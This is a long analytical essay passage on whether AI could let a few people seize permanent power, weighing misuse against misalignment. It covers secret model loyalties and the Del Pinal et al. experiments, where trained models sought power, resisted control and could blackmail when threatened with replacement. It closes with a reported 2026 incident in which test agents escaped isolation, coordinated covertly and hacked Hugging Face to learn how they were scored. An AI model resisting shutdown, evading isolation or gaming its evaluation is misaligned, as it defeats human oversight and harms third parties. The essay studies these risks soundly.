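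His main reason is that totalitarian states have historically been rare. He thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely and probably reversible. He makes an exception for AI that is extremely good at persuading people or corrupting their values, which he finds hard to analyse. In his story "Silent Strings", an alliance of powerful interest groups uses such AI to spread a totalitarian ideology around the world. The alliance gets rich by dominating industry with AI, exploits the public's reasonable fear of the technology, and sells surveillance systems as the solution.

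Company leaders mostly do less damage in Martin's scenarios. In "Unchallengeable Monopoly", which he classes as decay, a company called AdvanTech manipulates the media, evades regulation and crushes its competitors, but never rules anybody.

Martin's ratings, like nonplus's percentages, rest on intuition. His report began from a 2019 survey of researchers about AI disasters, in which the median respondent rated their confidence in their own answers at 2 out of 7. The two assessments also measure different things. Martin reserves "totalitarianism" for a permanent order that is plainly horrible. He puts pleasant but permanent regimes in another category, which he gives question marks for both plausibility and severity. Nonplus counts any future that fewer than 25 people control, whatever it is like to live in. Someone who expects most such rulers to be fairly mild could therefore accept both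 the 23% and Martin's low rating.

Totalitarian states have been rare, which is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the risk, but history will be less informative if rulers stop needing human soldiers and officials.

### Whether a usurper has to be malicious

Hardly anyone who seizes power thinks of himself as malicious. The Los Angeles Times column quotes an old argument for one-man rule from Herodotus: "Nothing can be found better than the rule of the one best man." Herodotus attributes the line to Darius, who soon becomes king of Persia. The column's more recent example is Lee Kuan Yew, the founder of modern Singapore, who sincerely believed that a developing country needed discipline more than democracy.

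Anyone who knowingly seeks unchecked power counts as a malicious actor, whatever their reasons. A president who used loyal robots to cancel an election would qualify even if he were convinced that his opponents would ruin the country. A definition that required cruelty or greed would leave out many of the worst rulers in history, who believed in what they were doing, and it would depend on private convictions that nobody else can check.

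A harder case is someone who acquires unchecked power without wanting it. A president might take over an AI company because he thinks its executives are planning a coup, and honestly intend to give up his emergency powers within a year. He isn't malicious at first, but if he keeps finding reasons to extend those powers, he becomes so at some point, perhaps without ever making a decision he would recognise as seizing power. How he treats the people who could still stop him is better evidence of his intentions than his speeches. Letting courts review his orders and holding the next election on time would suggest that he expects to leave office.

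The 23% figure covers more than malicious actors. It could include people who gained control lawfully or without planning to, so the risk from malicious actors alone is lower by an unknown amount.

It makes more sense to count presidents and other officeholders as "individuals" than to limit the term to private people. Someone might also object that a president acts through an office and commands resources that no private person has, but the decision to abuse that office is still one person's, and AI reduces the number of others who have to agree. The definition matters because the control route mostly involves officeholders and hardly applies to private people.

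A company can monitor a private user, refuse his requests and ban him. These remedies are less reliable when the customer is a head of government, because he has legal authority over the people who would have to ban him.

### Checks on leaders in late 2026

The newest check on company leaders is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside an AI company. Dario Amodei called for such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit them. By November, OpenAI had announced what Zvi calls "somewhat embedded evaluators" (*AI #195*). Amodei has since published a second essay, which Zvi describes as a five-part proposal for AI legislation together with steps Anthropic has taken on its own (*AI #197*).

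Evaluators could make a model's secret loyalty much harder to hide if they can inspect how the company trains its models. Evaluators who only test whether a finished model will help make a weapon might never learn whose orders the company's internal systems follow. They would also need someone outside the company to report to. A chief executive with something to hide could end their access unless the law required the company to admit them.

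Boards are another check. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation board committee that governs safety and security across OpenAI, according to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). Speaking only for himself, he argued in those lectures that AI development should probably slow down now. It is encouraging that a board member will say so in public. But a board can stop a chief executive only if it learns of his plan in time and the company's staff and AI systems then obey it.

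Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, which should bring it more outside scrutiny. But shareholders are a weak protection against this danger. The East India Company answered to its shareholders while it ruled much of India.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticises it for leaving the companies to police themselves. The accord recommends internal controls and assigns audits to the companies' own boards, but no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. It would therefore do little to restrain a chief executive who controlled his board. It is weakest against D2, in which a head of government and the leading AI companies would work together, because those are the same parties that signed it.

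Companies can restrain a government by refusing to supply it, but one company's refusal does little if the government can buy from a competitor or force the company to comply. Mukunda describes Anthropic's dispute with the American defence department over the company's refusal to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. He also mentions reports that the military used Anthropic's systems in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. OpenAI has a defence contract worth up to $200 million and works with the weapons company Anduril on countering drones.

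None of these measures would restrain a foreign autocrat, so A1 depends largely on what other countries do. Buchanan wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and use its lead for national security, while keeping both companies and the state from becoming too powerful. That will be difficult, because the race with China gives an American president and the leading AI companies good reasons to work more closely together, which is also how D2 could begin.

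## Whether seized power could become permanent

Anyone who seized power in one of these ways would still have to keep it, and every past tyrant has lost power or died. Premise (5), that those who gained control through AI could make it permanent, depends on what ended past tyrannies and whether AI would remove those causes.

### Why tyrannies have ended

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes had to be short-lived or were just unlucky. Such regimes try to remake human nature, using an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. They killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones didn't last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell in under thirteen years, Soviet terror eased after Stalin died, and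 Chinese life became more normal soon after Mao's death. Caplan has very few cases to go on, since the Soviet bloc collapsed more or less together and counts as roughly one case. He notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have lasted much longer.

Caplan attributes the decline of totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China mostly to the deaths of its leaders. Stalin and Mao faced no serious threat at home while they lived, but neither could control who came next. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have avoided the country's collapse by considering only hard-liners in 1985, when it chose Gorbachev. He suggests that future regimes might keep a leader alive indefinitely, or screen his possible successors with brain scans and genetic tests.

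A ruler could also leave power to an AI system trained to pursue his goals. But he would have to trust it, and rulers have often refused to name an heir for fear of creating a rival. A system kept switched off until his death would threaten him less, but he would never see how it governed.

Tyrants also fall when the people who serve them stop obeying. Romania's army changed sides in December 1989, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead within days. Loyal robots and software would remove much of this danger to a ruler, for the same reasons they would make a coup easier. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would prolong a regime, because the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat was sceptics inside the party who hid their doubts. But a regime whose officials were AI systems would hardly need a party, so it would have far fewer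 insiders who could lose faith.

Revolt and economic failure seem to be weaker protections against permanent rule than one might hope. Caplan argues that communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, the regimes could have continued the old policies, but the new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for them. A regime that got its income from automated factories could withstand even more misery among its people.

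The remaining threat is foreign rivals, who can end a tyranny by invading it, as the Allies did to Nazi Germany. Caplan thinks they do as much damage by example, because party leaders who travel see that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and lose confidence in their own system. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea has, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and eventually falls behind countries that could remove it. AI would ease this dilemma if it could supply new ideas, but the foreign rivals would still exist.

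Removing most of these causes might not make a regime permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five independently has a 0.4% chance of ending a regime in any year. The regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about one in 500 million. If AI removes four of the causes, that chance rises to only 1.8%. But a regime could last forever even if the risk never reached zero. If the remaining 0.4% annual risk halves every century, as the rulers learn from their mistakes and their opponents lose hope, the chance that the regime never falls is about 45%. Whether a regime could be permanent therefore depends on whether the dangers to it would keep shrinking.

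### Preserving a ruler's aims

The best-known argument that seized power could become permanent is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Lock-in is a state of affairs that its beneficiaries can preserve indefinitely. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve a wide range of values and pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It is mainly about feasibility, and much less about how likely anyone is to do this.

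A ruler who wanted to keep power permanently would begin by recording his aims. Constitutions and holy books last a long time, but their readers come to disagree about what they mean. An AI system trained to judge as the ruler would, or an emulation of his brain if that ever becomes possible, could answer questions about cases that no one had written down. Computers can also copy such a system exactly, whereas a human teacher can't pass on his views to a pupil exactly.

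The ruler would then need a workforce to carry out these aims. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI systems could fill the posts that soldiers, police and officials hold now, so the institution would not have to persuade each new generation to believe in it. The designers would first have to solve alignment well enough for the systems to follow the recorded aims.

Finally, the institution would have to correct its own errors. It could keep copies of the record in many places and compare them regularly. If each copy has a 1% chance of a given fault between checks, and the faults are independent, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With nine copies, it is wrong about once in 80 million checks. A system whose outlook had changed after long experience could be restarted from its original state, and recently started systems could inspect those that had run longer.

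This is a convincing answer to the worry that stored information decays. It is much less convincing about mistakes that all the copies share, since comparing nine copies cannot reveal an error that all nine contain. The designers might have trained the system to please the ruler instead of doing what he wanted, and nobody might notice until the two differed. The ruler's wishes may also be vague or contradictory. Wanting "order" and "greatness" for his country does not settle what to do about colonies around other stars, and a perfect record of his mind would leave that question undecided.

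But a regime can be permanent without following its founder's wishes. If its aims drift slowly while its machines go on crushing all opposition, the founder has failed, but everybody else is still shut out of power. The drift matters to premise (5) only if it eventually leads the system to let other people into power, or makes it too incompetent to keep them out.

### A world with a single authority

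In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain. The term applies however the agency governs, so a singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a dominant AI system or even a set of rules that everyone reliably enforced.

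A tyranny that was also a singleton would escape the dilemma Caplan describes. No foreign army could overthrow it, and its elite would have no freer country to compare it with. It could also stop innovating without falling behind anyone. Caplan points out that banning all change is easier than banning only the changes that threaten the regime. He thinks a few totalitarian states could also be fairly stable side by side, as in George Orwell's *1984*, because every country would be equally miserable.

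Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. These are one economist's guesses, and a thousand years is well short of forever. But the 250-fold difference between the last two estimates shows how much he thinks the number of countries matters, though he thinks even a single world government would probably not become a lasting tyranny.

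Bostrom and Caplan disagreed about whether anyone could create a singleton by force. Bostrom had suggested that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in a footnote that, with modern communications, nobody could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. The short leads of today's AI companies support Caplan's view for now, though a sudden acceleration of AI research could change that.

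A more realistic danger for a would-be world ruler is that a rival survives with nuclear weapons, which could deter him from attacking even if he had by far the best AI. But seized power could become permanent without conquest. Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and arm. A handful of autocrats might make such an agreement to protect themselves from one another and from their own people. Each would have to believe that the AI systems enforcing it were not secretly loyal to someone else.

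### Why nobody could be sure

Rulers who share power often quarrel over it. Octavian, Antony and Lepidus divided the Roman world between them in 43 BC, and by 30 BC only Octavian was still in power. If several people seized control together, each controlling their own AI systems, they might quarrel too. This is a good reason to doubt that a particular group would last, but the Roman quarrel did not bring back the republic. Octavian founded a monarchy that outlived him by centuries. A quarrel among people with AI-designed weapons could also be far more destructive than Rome's civil wars.

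Nobody can test in advance whether a regime will be permanent. If a regime has survived for *n* years, we can rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, only an annual risk of collapse above about 3/*n*. A century of survival is therefore compatible with a 3% chance of collapse every year. Showing in this way that the risk was below one in a million a year would take three million years of observation. Small-scale experiments could show whether AI systems keep their aims over many copies and restarts, but not how they would behave after governing a world for ten thousand years.

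A sceptic can fairly say that the longer estimates in *AGI and Lock-in* go far beyond any evidence. The defence would be that digital copying, error correction and resistance to ageing are well understood, so the paper combines known methods without assuming new physics. That supports the conclusion that the usual causes of collapse could be much weaker, but it cannot rule out a cause that has never taken effect because every regime so far has collapsed for another reason first.

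The uncertainty also matters less because, on Greaves's expected-value definition, a takeover could count as existential without proof that it would last forever. Premise (5) is fairly strong only for a ruler who has no rivals and whose AI reliably obeys him. Nearly all the tyrants one can imagine arising in the next few years would lack at least one of these advantages, so the premise is weak for them.

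### Who tends to win power

According to premise (6), most of the value of the future would be lost if someone did rule forever. This is easiest to believe if the ruler is cruel, and there is some reason to expect that. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann examine four "dark" personality traits that tend to occur together: Machiavellianism (manipulating people without regard to morality), narcissism, psychopathy, and sadism (taking pleasure in other people's suffering). Mild forms are common, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few people in whom one or more of these traits are very strong, among whom they include Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Hitler had a film made of the deaths of men who had plotted against him and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched it repeatedly.

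Althaus and Baumann think the struggle for power may favour such people. Narcissists and Machiavellians want power more than most people do, and where the law is weak, anyone reluctant to betray or murder a colleague is at a disadvantage. Other people are also bad at recognising them, as when Churchill and Truman both thought they could trust Stalin. Psychologists mostly study psychopaths in prison, who may be very different from those with enough self-control to stay out.

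As a hypothetical example, suppose 1% of people have very strong dark traits and are ten times as likely as anyone else to seize absolute power. They would still make up only about 9% of usurpers. To make up half, they would have to be about 100 times as likely. Most usurpers could therefore have fairly ordinary personalities even if selection for dark traits were strong.

The historical evidence is also hard to interpret. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may be quicker to see malevolence in leaders who did great harm, that power corrupts, and that extremist ideologies have probably mattered much more than personality. They add that cruel people are drawn to such ideologies and can make them worse. Stalin, Khrushchev and Gorbachev were all Marxist-Leninists, but Stalin killed far more people than the other two.

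AI could make people with dark traits either less or more likely to take and keep power. A usurper with AI systems that obey him needs fewer human followers, so he has less need for the charm and skill at intrigue that dark traits may provide. But those systems might also keep obeying a leader so obviously monstrous that human followers could abandon him. Permanent rule by a sadist would clearly be an existential catastrophe. Althaus and Baumann note that nobody would be left to restrain him, and Caplan wonders whether eternal totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

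### What a well-meaning few might miss

Premise (6) is harder to defend if the rulers mean well. The usual argument starts from the claim that only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the possible value, which Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* calls "no easy eutopia". Suppose a ruler faced five unrelated moral questions, such as which beings matter and what makes a life go well, and a mistake on any one of them would lose most of that value. If he had a 60% chance of getting each one right, he would have about an 8% chance of getting them all right.

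A society with many moral outlooks can discover its mistakes in a way that a uniform one cannot. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog The Splintered Mind, reports a draft paper in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen make this argument. They say society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few prove to be advances, as the case against slavery did. If an eighteenth-century ruler had made the respectable opinions of his day permanent, slavery might have become permanent too.

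Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how many people would have to share power to avoid such a loss. In its main model, most people are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life in this galaxy and don't much care what happens to other galaxies. A few are "bodhisattvas" (a Buddhist term for people devoted to saving others), who are strongly motivated to use everything they have to pursue the correct values. About as many are "rivals", who also want the distant galaxies, but for something incompatible with those values. The bodhisattvas and rivals divide those galaxies in proportion to their numbers, and the bodhisattvas' share determines how much of the possible value the future achieves.

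If a fraction *p* of people are bodhisattvas and *q* are rivals, the expected share of value achieved by *N* randomly chosen powerholders is

p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ].

Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom might ruin everything, for example by starting a reckless race for the galaxies. The table uses Forethought's illustrative figure of one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people. Its last column adds one destroyer per 100,000 people, which is within Forethought's guessed range.

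| People sharing power | Expected share of value | Expected share if there may be destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 million | 50% | 0.002% |

On these figures, 25 random people would lose more than 99% of what was possible, even if none of them was malicious, because they would probably include no bodhisattva and so nobody would use the distant galaxies well. But diversity also has a drawback. The last column shows that a million powerholders would almost certainly include a destroyer. Forethought gives this less weight because it thinks one person is unlikely to be able to do so much damage unopposed. It also warns that having more powerholders makes conflict more likely and cooperation harder. In its models, the best number is between 10,000 and a million, but it suspects that the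 true figure is higher, partly because the models leave out fairness and the bad character of people who carry out coups.

Another model concerns goods that everyone values slightly. Suppose each ruler cares most about some project of his own and gets only a thousandth as much satisfaction from spending the same amount on a shared good. A ruler acting alone will never pay for the shared good. But if 1,000 rulers all agree to pay for it, each gets as much satisfaction from the combined spending as he would have from his own project, and if more than 1,000 agree, they all gain. A small clique could therefore neglect a good that all its members valued.

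If only a few people ruled, they would also hear few arguments. A sole ruler may be surrounded by human or AI flatterers who never make him defend his opinions. Forethought expects most of the benefit of honest disagreement to come from having ten to a hundred independent powerholders. It adds that people who seize power together are likely to be colleagues with similar views, so 25 conspirators may differ much less in opinion than 25 strangers.

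The models make the assumptions clear, but they don't provide independent evidence for the conclusion. Forethought's own estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in a million to one in four. At one in four, a single ruler chosen at random would have a 25% chance of being one, which is 2,500 times the table's figure of 0.01%. The models also assume that there is a correct morality and that value grows in proportion to resources, so leaving a galaxy empty loses as much value as ruining it.

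### What abundance and decency might save

People who reject that last assumption can be much more hopeful. If AI made the world 10,000 times richer and a ruler kept 99.9% of the output, the remaining 0.1% would still be ten times what the world produces today. He could end poverty and disease and barely notice the cost. Someone who thinks that what matters most is whether people have good lives, and that extra galaxies add little, might conclude that even a slightly kind ruler would preserve most of the future's value. But his subjects would depend on his kindness forever, with no recourse if he stopped being kind.

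A ruler might also improve his values by thinking about them. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an analogy with flying machines in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. In the same way, people with patient AI advisers might reach a very good future by aiming for it, even if very few possible futures are that good. People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are unconvinced that this shows their values would converge, since agreement about food and medicine may not extend to what anyone should do with a galaxy.

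They also think groups with different values could reach a good future by trading. Environmentalists might keep the Earth wild while utilitarians filled distant galaxies with happy people, and both would get most of what they wanted. But this requires both groups to have something to trade. A sole ruler doesn't need anyone's agreement, so a good future would depend on him reflecting well. An early lock-in could also stop him, or anyone after him, from acting on a better idea.

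Some autocrats have been fairly decent. Althaus and Baumann mention Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Juan Carlos of Spain. Marcus Aurelius was succeeded by his son Commodus, who ruled terribly, so a technology that preserved rulers' values would at least have preserved some good ones. Juan Carlos is a more encouraging example, because he inherited a dictator's powers and helped Spain become a democracy. Perhaps the clearest sign that a ruler was good would be that he could have made his power permanent but arranged for it to end. Premise (5) would then be false of him, and (6) would not matter.

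### The mild dictator again

It is still hard to say whether a kindly dictator's rule would be an existential catastrophe if he ruled forever, kept the population small and forbade people to settle other planets. A totalist, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, can say that it would be, and so can a committed democrat. Someone who cares mainly about the comfort of the people who do exist need not agree.

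Forethought's *Better Futures* essays use "existential catastrophe" only for a near-total loss of value and treat the quality of any future that avoids one as a separate matter. By that definition, rule by many mild dictators would be a terrible failure to flourish but not an existential catastrophe.

If nearly every future falls far short of the best possible one, it is also harder to show that a well-meaning ruler's takeover would be existential. Greaves's test compares the ruler's future with what would have happened otherwise, not with the best possible future. Suppose he achieves 0.01% of the possible value. If free societies would have achieved 50% on average, he has destroyed almost all of that value, and the takeover is existential on any reasonable threshold. If they would have achieved only 0.02%, he has destroyed half, which falls short of her 90% threshold and only just reaches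 the 50% one. Calling the takeover existential therefore requires two claims that are in tension. Good futures must be so hard to reach that a well-meaning ruler would miss them, yet free societies must be able to reach them often.

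## Whether misuse is less severe than a misaligned system

Someone who accepts that misuse could be catastrophic may still think a misaligned AI system would be worse, because human attackers are slow and mortal and seldom want everyone dead, so some people would probably survive an attack. Even a bad human ruler would also share some values with his subjects, while an AI system might share none. A third argument is that conquering the world with a system that doesn't obey you is hard, so humanity would have to overcome misalignment before the worst kinds of misuse were possible. This argument is about which danger comes first, and it could be true even if a human takeover would be just as bad.

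### Slow, mortal attackers

A lone attacker would struggle to pursue the survivors of a collapse, but a misaligned system with its own robots, factories and power stations would not depend on the collapsed economy. It also would not age, and its copies could work in many places at once.

But this compares an AI system with a person working alone, and a malicious person may have AI too. If he orders a capable system to hunt down the survivors and it obeys, it can carry on after he dies. The system can keep going just as long whoever gave it the aim, so the difference is in motive, since very few people would give that order.

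A misaligned system might not need such an unusual motive. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the usual argument, called instrumental convergence. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would have the same reason to seek them. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems would have a reason to acquire more computers and to stop people from switching it off. It might kill or displace everyone in the process, even if it didn't hate anyone.

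There are two good objections to this argument. A moderate amount of power might serve most goals as well as an extreme amount, without the need to fight humanity for it. And a trained system might follow a loose collection of habits, each triggered by certain situations, instead of pursuing one goal everywhere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that some goals have no natural stopping point, that any system worth calling AGI would be able to plan, and that habits can include seeking power if training rewarded it. They claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would probably take extensive empirical evidence.

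People can also do terrible harm without wanting anyone dead. Nielsen notes that colonial powers often destroyed or oppressed indigenous peoples more out of indifference than malice, because those peoples were in the way. A usurper might treat the rest of humanity similarly if he no longer needed their work. So although the slowness and rarity of human attackers are good reasons to expect less harm from a lone terrorist than from a misaligned superintelligence, they are much weaker reasons to feel safe from a ruler.

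### Whether a superintelligence would take orders

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known defenders of the view that misalignment is a more severe danger than misuse. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, regardless of who built it or why.

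Soares summarises the case in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025). Modern AI systems are "grown not crafted". Developers run a training process that adjusts a huge number of parameters until the system performs well, but they don't write its aims line by line and can't simply read them off afterwards. In an interview with Persuasion, Soares agreed that this makes AI different from the Y2K bug, an error in instructions that people had written and could correct.

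According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares believe humanity could solve alignment by trial and error, the way the pioneers of flight learned to build planes they could control, though some died in the process. They fear that superintelligence may allow only one try. To use an invented number, if each attempt had a 20% chance of going well, ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of producing at least one success.

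If they are right, a would-be dictator would gain nothing by building a superintelligence, because he would die with everyone else. They could still think misuse would be severe if alignment succeeded. Malo Bourgon, of the same institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that someone who had such a system would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else.

However, the argument is about superintelligence, and much misuse needs far less, so misuse could come first. An attacker making a pathogen needs a competent adviser, and a general planning a coup needs robots that obey him for a few days. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that partial alignment could combine the two dangers, if a system were obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order but not to stay under control afterwards.

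The argument also depends on a forecast that alignment will fail. Lawfare notes that in 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard", and that he has stayed as pessimistic since. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *a* be the chance that alignment works well enough for someone to direct a superintelligence, *m* the chance that a few people then take over, and *t* the chance that the system takes over if alignment fails. The total chance of a takeover is

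a × m + (1 − a) × t,

and misalignment accounts for more of it than misuse if

a < t / (t + m).

The anonymous forecaster nonplus put *m* at about 23%. With that estimate and a *t* of 90%, misalignment is the larger danger if alignment's chance of success is below about 80%. If *t* is only 10%, because most misaligned systems are just useless or annoying, misuse is the larger danger if that chance is at least 30%. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should therefore worry mostly about misalignment, but this follows from his view of *a* and *t* and doesn't show that a human takeover would be less severe.

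### Whether a human ruler would be better

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by humans. He calls the piece a rough research note and is not very confident in it.

Davidson starts by comparing how people and AI systems get their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from them during their lives. Developers can watch an AI system much more closely in training and reward it for being honest and kind. Davidson thinks present systems are already nicer than most people and expects this to continue, although developers may mistakenly reward very capable systems for deceiving them.

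Davidson compares the kind of AI that would seize power with the kind of human who would, neither of which is typical. Nobody knows much about the values of future AI systems, so the worst of them could be far worse than the worst people, even if the average system was better than the average person.

An invented example shows how this could reverse the comparison. Suppose we score values from 0 to 100 by how good a future they would lead to. Nine in ten AI systems score 80 and the tenth scores 0, while nine in ten people score 50 and the tenth scores 20. The average is 72 for AI systems and 47 for people. But if only the worst tenth of each group would seize power, an AI system that seized power would score 0 and a person who did so would score 20.

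Davidson doubts that bad values are the main reason an AI system would seize power. A system with good values might take over because training failed to make it accept correction or respect the law. If such failures were unrelated to the system's other values, the average AI usurper in the example would score 72. A mixture of the two causes is more likely, and the AI usurper would still score higher on average as long as fewer than about 72% of AI takeovers came from the worst tenth of systems and the rest from systems with typical values.

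Human usurpers could also be unusually bad. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed, and people can want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which an indifferent machine would not. But he says a ruler with unlimited wealth might behave better than he did while gaining power, because he would have less reason to mistreat people. Davidson also thinks a superintelligent system would avoid stupid and extremely damaging mistakes that a human ruler might make, though a ruler who took good advice from AI would avoid them too.

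The weakest part of the case is the inference from today's chatbots. Davidson himself warns that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success, such as writing software. This could give them a strong drive to finish projects efficiently and very little concern for people, and they might then waste much of the future. He still expects AI to care about things that humans would recognise as worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this, and observing systems that are too weak to take over can't settle the disagreement.

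The comparison also depends on how much human survival matters. A human ruler would keep at least one human alive, and probably others for company. A well-meaning AI might keep everyone alive. Someone who cares only about total welfare might also rate highly an AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with happy artificial minds, though most people would presumably still call that the worst possible outcome. Davidson's argument is strongest when the human ruler is a sadist and the AI has roughly decent values. A human ruler who is merely vain is clearly better than an AI that wants something worthless.

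### When alignment makes misuse easier

Nielsen thinks it matters little whether people or machines control a superintelligence, because the danger is the power it confers, which could be ruinous either way. He thinks too much attention to rogue AI has done harm in two ways. People who find rogue AI implausible dismiss existential risk altogether. Those who take it seriously work on alignment, which makes AI easier to sell and so brings dangerous abilities sooner.

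He calls alignment a form of safety that the market supplies, because customers want systems that do as they ask. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against dangerous technologies spreading to other people. He accepts that alignment work reduces some risks and doesn't claim that rogue AI won't happen.

One technique that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine is constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites answers according to a list of written principles, and developers then train a model on the results. Its creators admitted that it also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems", since anyone can write a different list. Another technique, representation engineering, alters a model's internal activity while it runs, and can make the model more honest or more dishonest. For now, only people with access to the model's inner workings can use it, so it helps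 developers, people who steal models and users of open-weight models more than ordinary customers.

Some safety work avoids this drawback. Robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under strange or hostile requests, makes a model harder to redirect. Slowing the race between companies, inspecting systems before release and making developers liable for harm should reduce both misuse and misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think social measures have more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover, since laws and institutions can affect who gets access to AI and how they use it, but could do little about a system already strong enough to overpower everyone.

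Alignment may reduce the total risk even if it helps malicious people. In the calculation above, suppose *t* is 90%, *m* is 23%, and alignment research raises *a* from 10% to 90%. The chance that people take over rises from about 2% to 21%, but the chance that AI does falls from 81% to 9%, so the total falls from 83% to 30%. For alignment to increase the expected loss, a human takeover would have to be nearly four times as bad as an AI takeover, which is possible only if the human outcome includes suffering much worse than extinction.

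Nielsen's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns whether anyone builds a superintelligence at all. If companies would hesitate to build a system they couldn't control, better alignment would remove that hesitation. If it raised the chance that somebody builds one from 30% to 90%, the overall risk would be 25% without the research and about 27% with it, so the research would not reduce the risk. But if competition would lead someone to build one anyway, the research helps a great deal. The disagreement mostly depends on how much alignment research speeds up AI, which nobody has measured.

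### Systems that refuse vicious orders

A system that refused to help anyone cause harm would be much less useful to a malicious person. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested whether such a system would be safe in other ways. They used constitutional AI to train models on three constitutions.

One constitution described a virtuous agent, roughly as Aristotle understood it, that is honest and just, pursues excellence, and has a sense of its own dignity. Another drew on Aristotle's infamous account of the "natural slave" and described an agent that accepts human authority and takes its goals from others. The last listed general principles for a helpful and harmless assistant. Del Pinal and colleagues first tested a small model, Mistral-7B, then repeated their main tests on two larger ones.

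The researchers measured ordinary misuse with a standard set of harmful requests, including requests for help with weapons, computer crime and harassment. Before any safety training, the small model gave unsafe answers to 96% of them. They measured what they call existential risk by asking the models whether they would endorse 779 statements on topics such as wanting power, escaping monitoring and standing their ground. They also tested how the larger models behaved in two sets of scenarios. In 50 scenarios, somebody with apparent authority pressed a model to give up control of something. In another 240, a model working as an office assistant read in its inbox that the organisation planned to replace or restrict it, and could protest, bargain or blackmail someone.

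The virtuous models scored worst on existential risk and the subordinate models by far the best, but the subordinate models were the least safe on ordinary misuse. Del Pinal and colleagues also took a model that already had general safety training and trained it further in either virtue or subordination. The virtue training made it more inclined to seek power and resist control. The subordination training made it less inclined to do either, but more willing to help with harmful requests.

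This is good evidence of a tension, since a system that habitually obeys people will also obey bad people. But the measure of existential risk is very broad. A model could score badly for seeking to improve itself, or for asking for a reason before accepting an order, as a conscientious civil servant might. Del Pinal and colleagues state that it doesn't measure a system's ultimate goals or how it would treat people.

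They also did not test whether a virtuous system would refuse to help with a coup. In a footnote, they suggest that very capable virtuous systems would probably be safe from malicious use, but this extrapolates from requests for much smaller crimes, and they plan to study it directly. Their results also suggest a less stark choice than the paper's title does. On the standard set of harmful requests, the models with the general constitution were about as safe as the virtuous ones, and they scored better on existential risk. So a system may be able to refuse criminals without acquiring all the pride that Aristotelian virtue involves, at least at the model sizes studied.

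### Agents that attacked unprompted

The danger of harm without a malicious user became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

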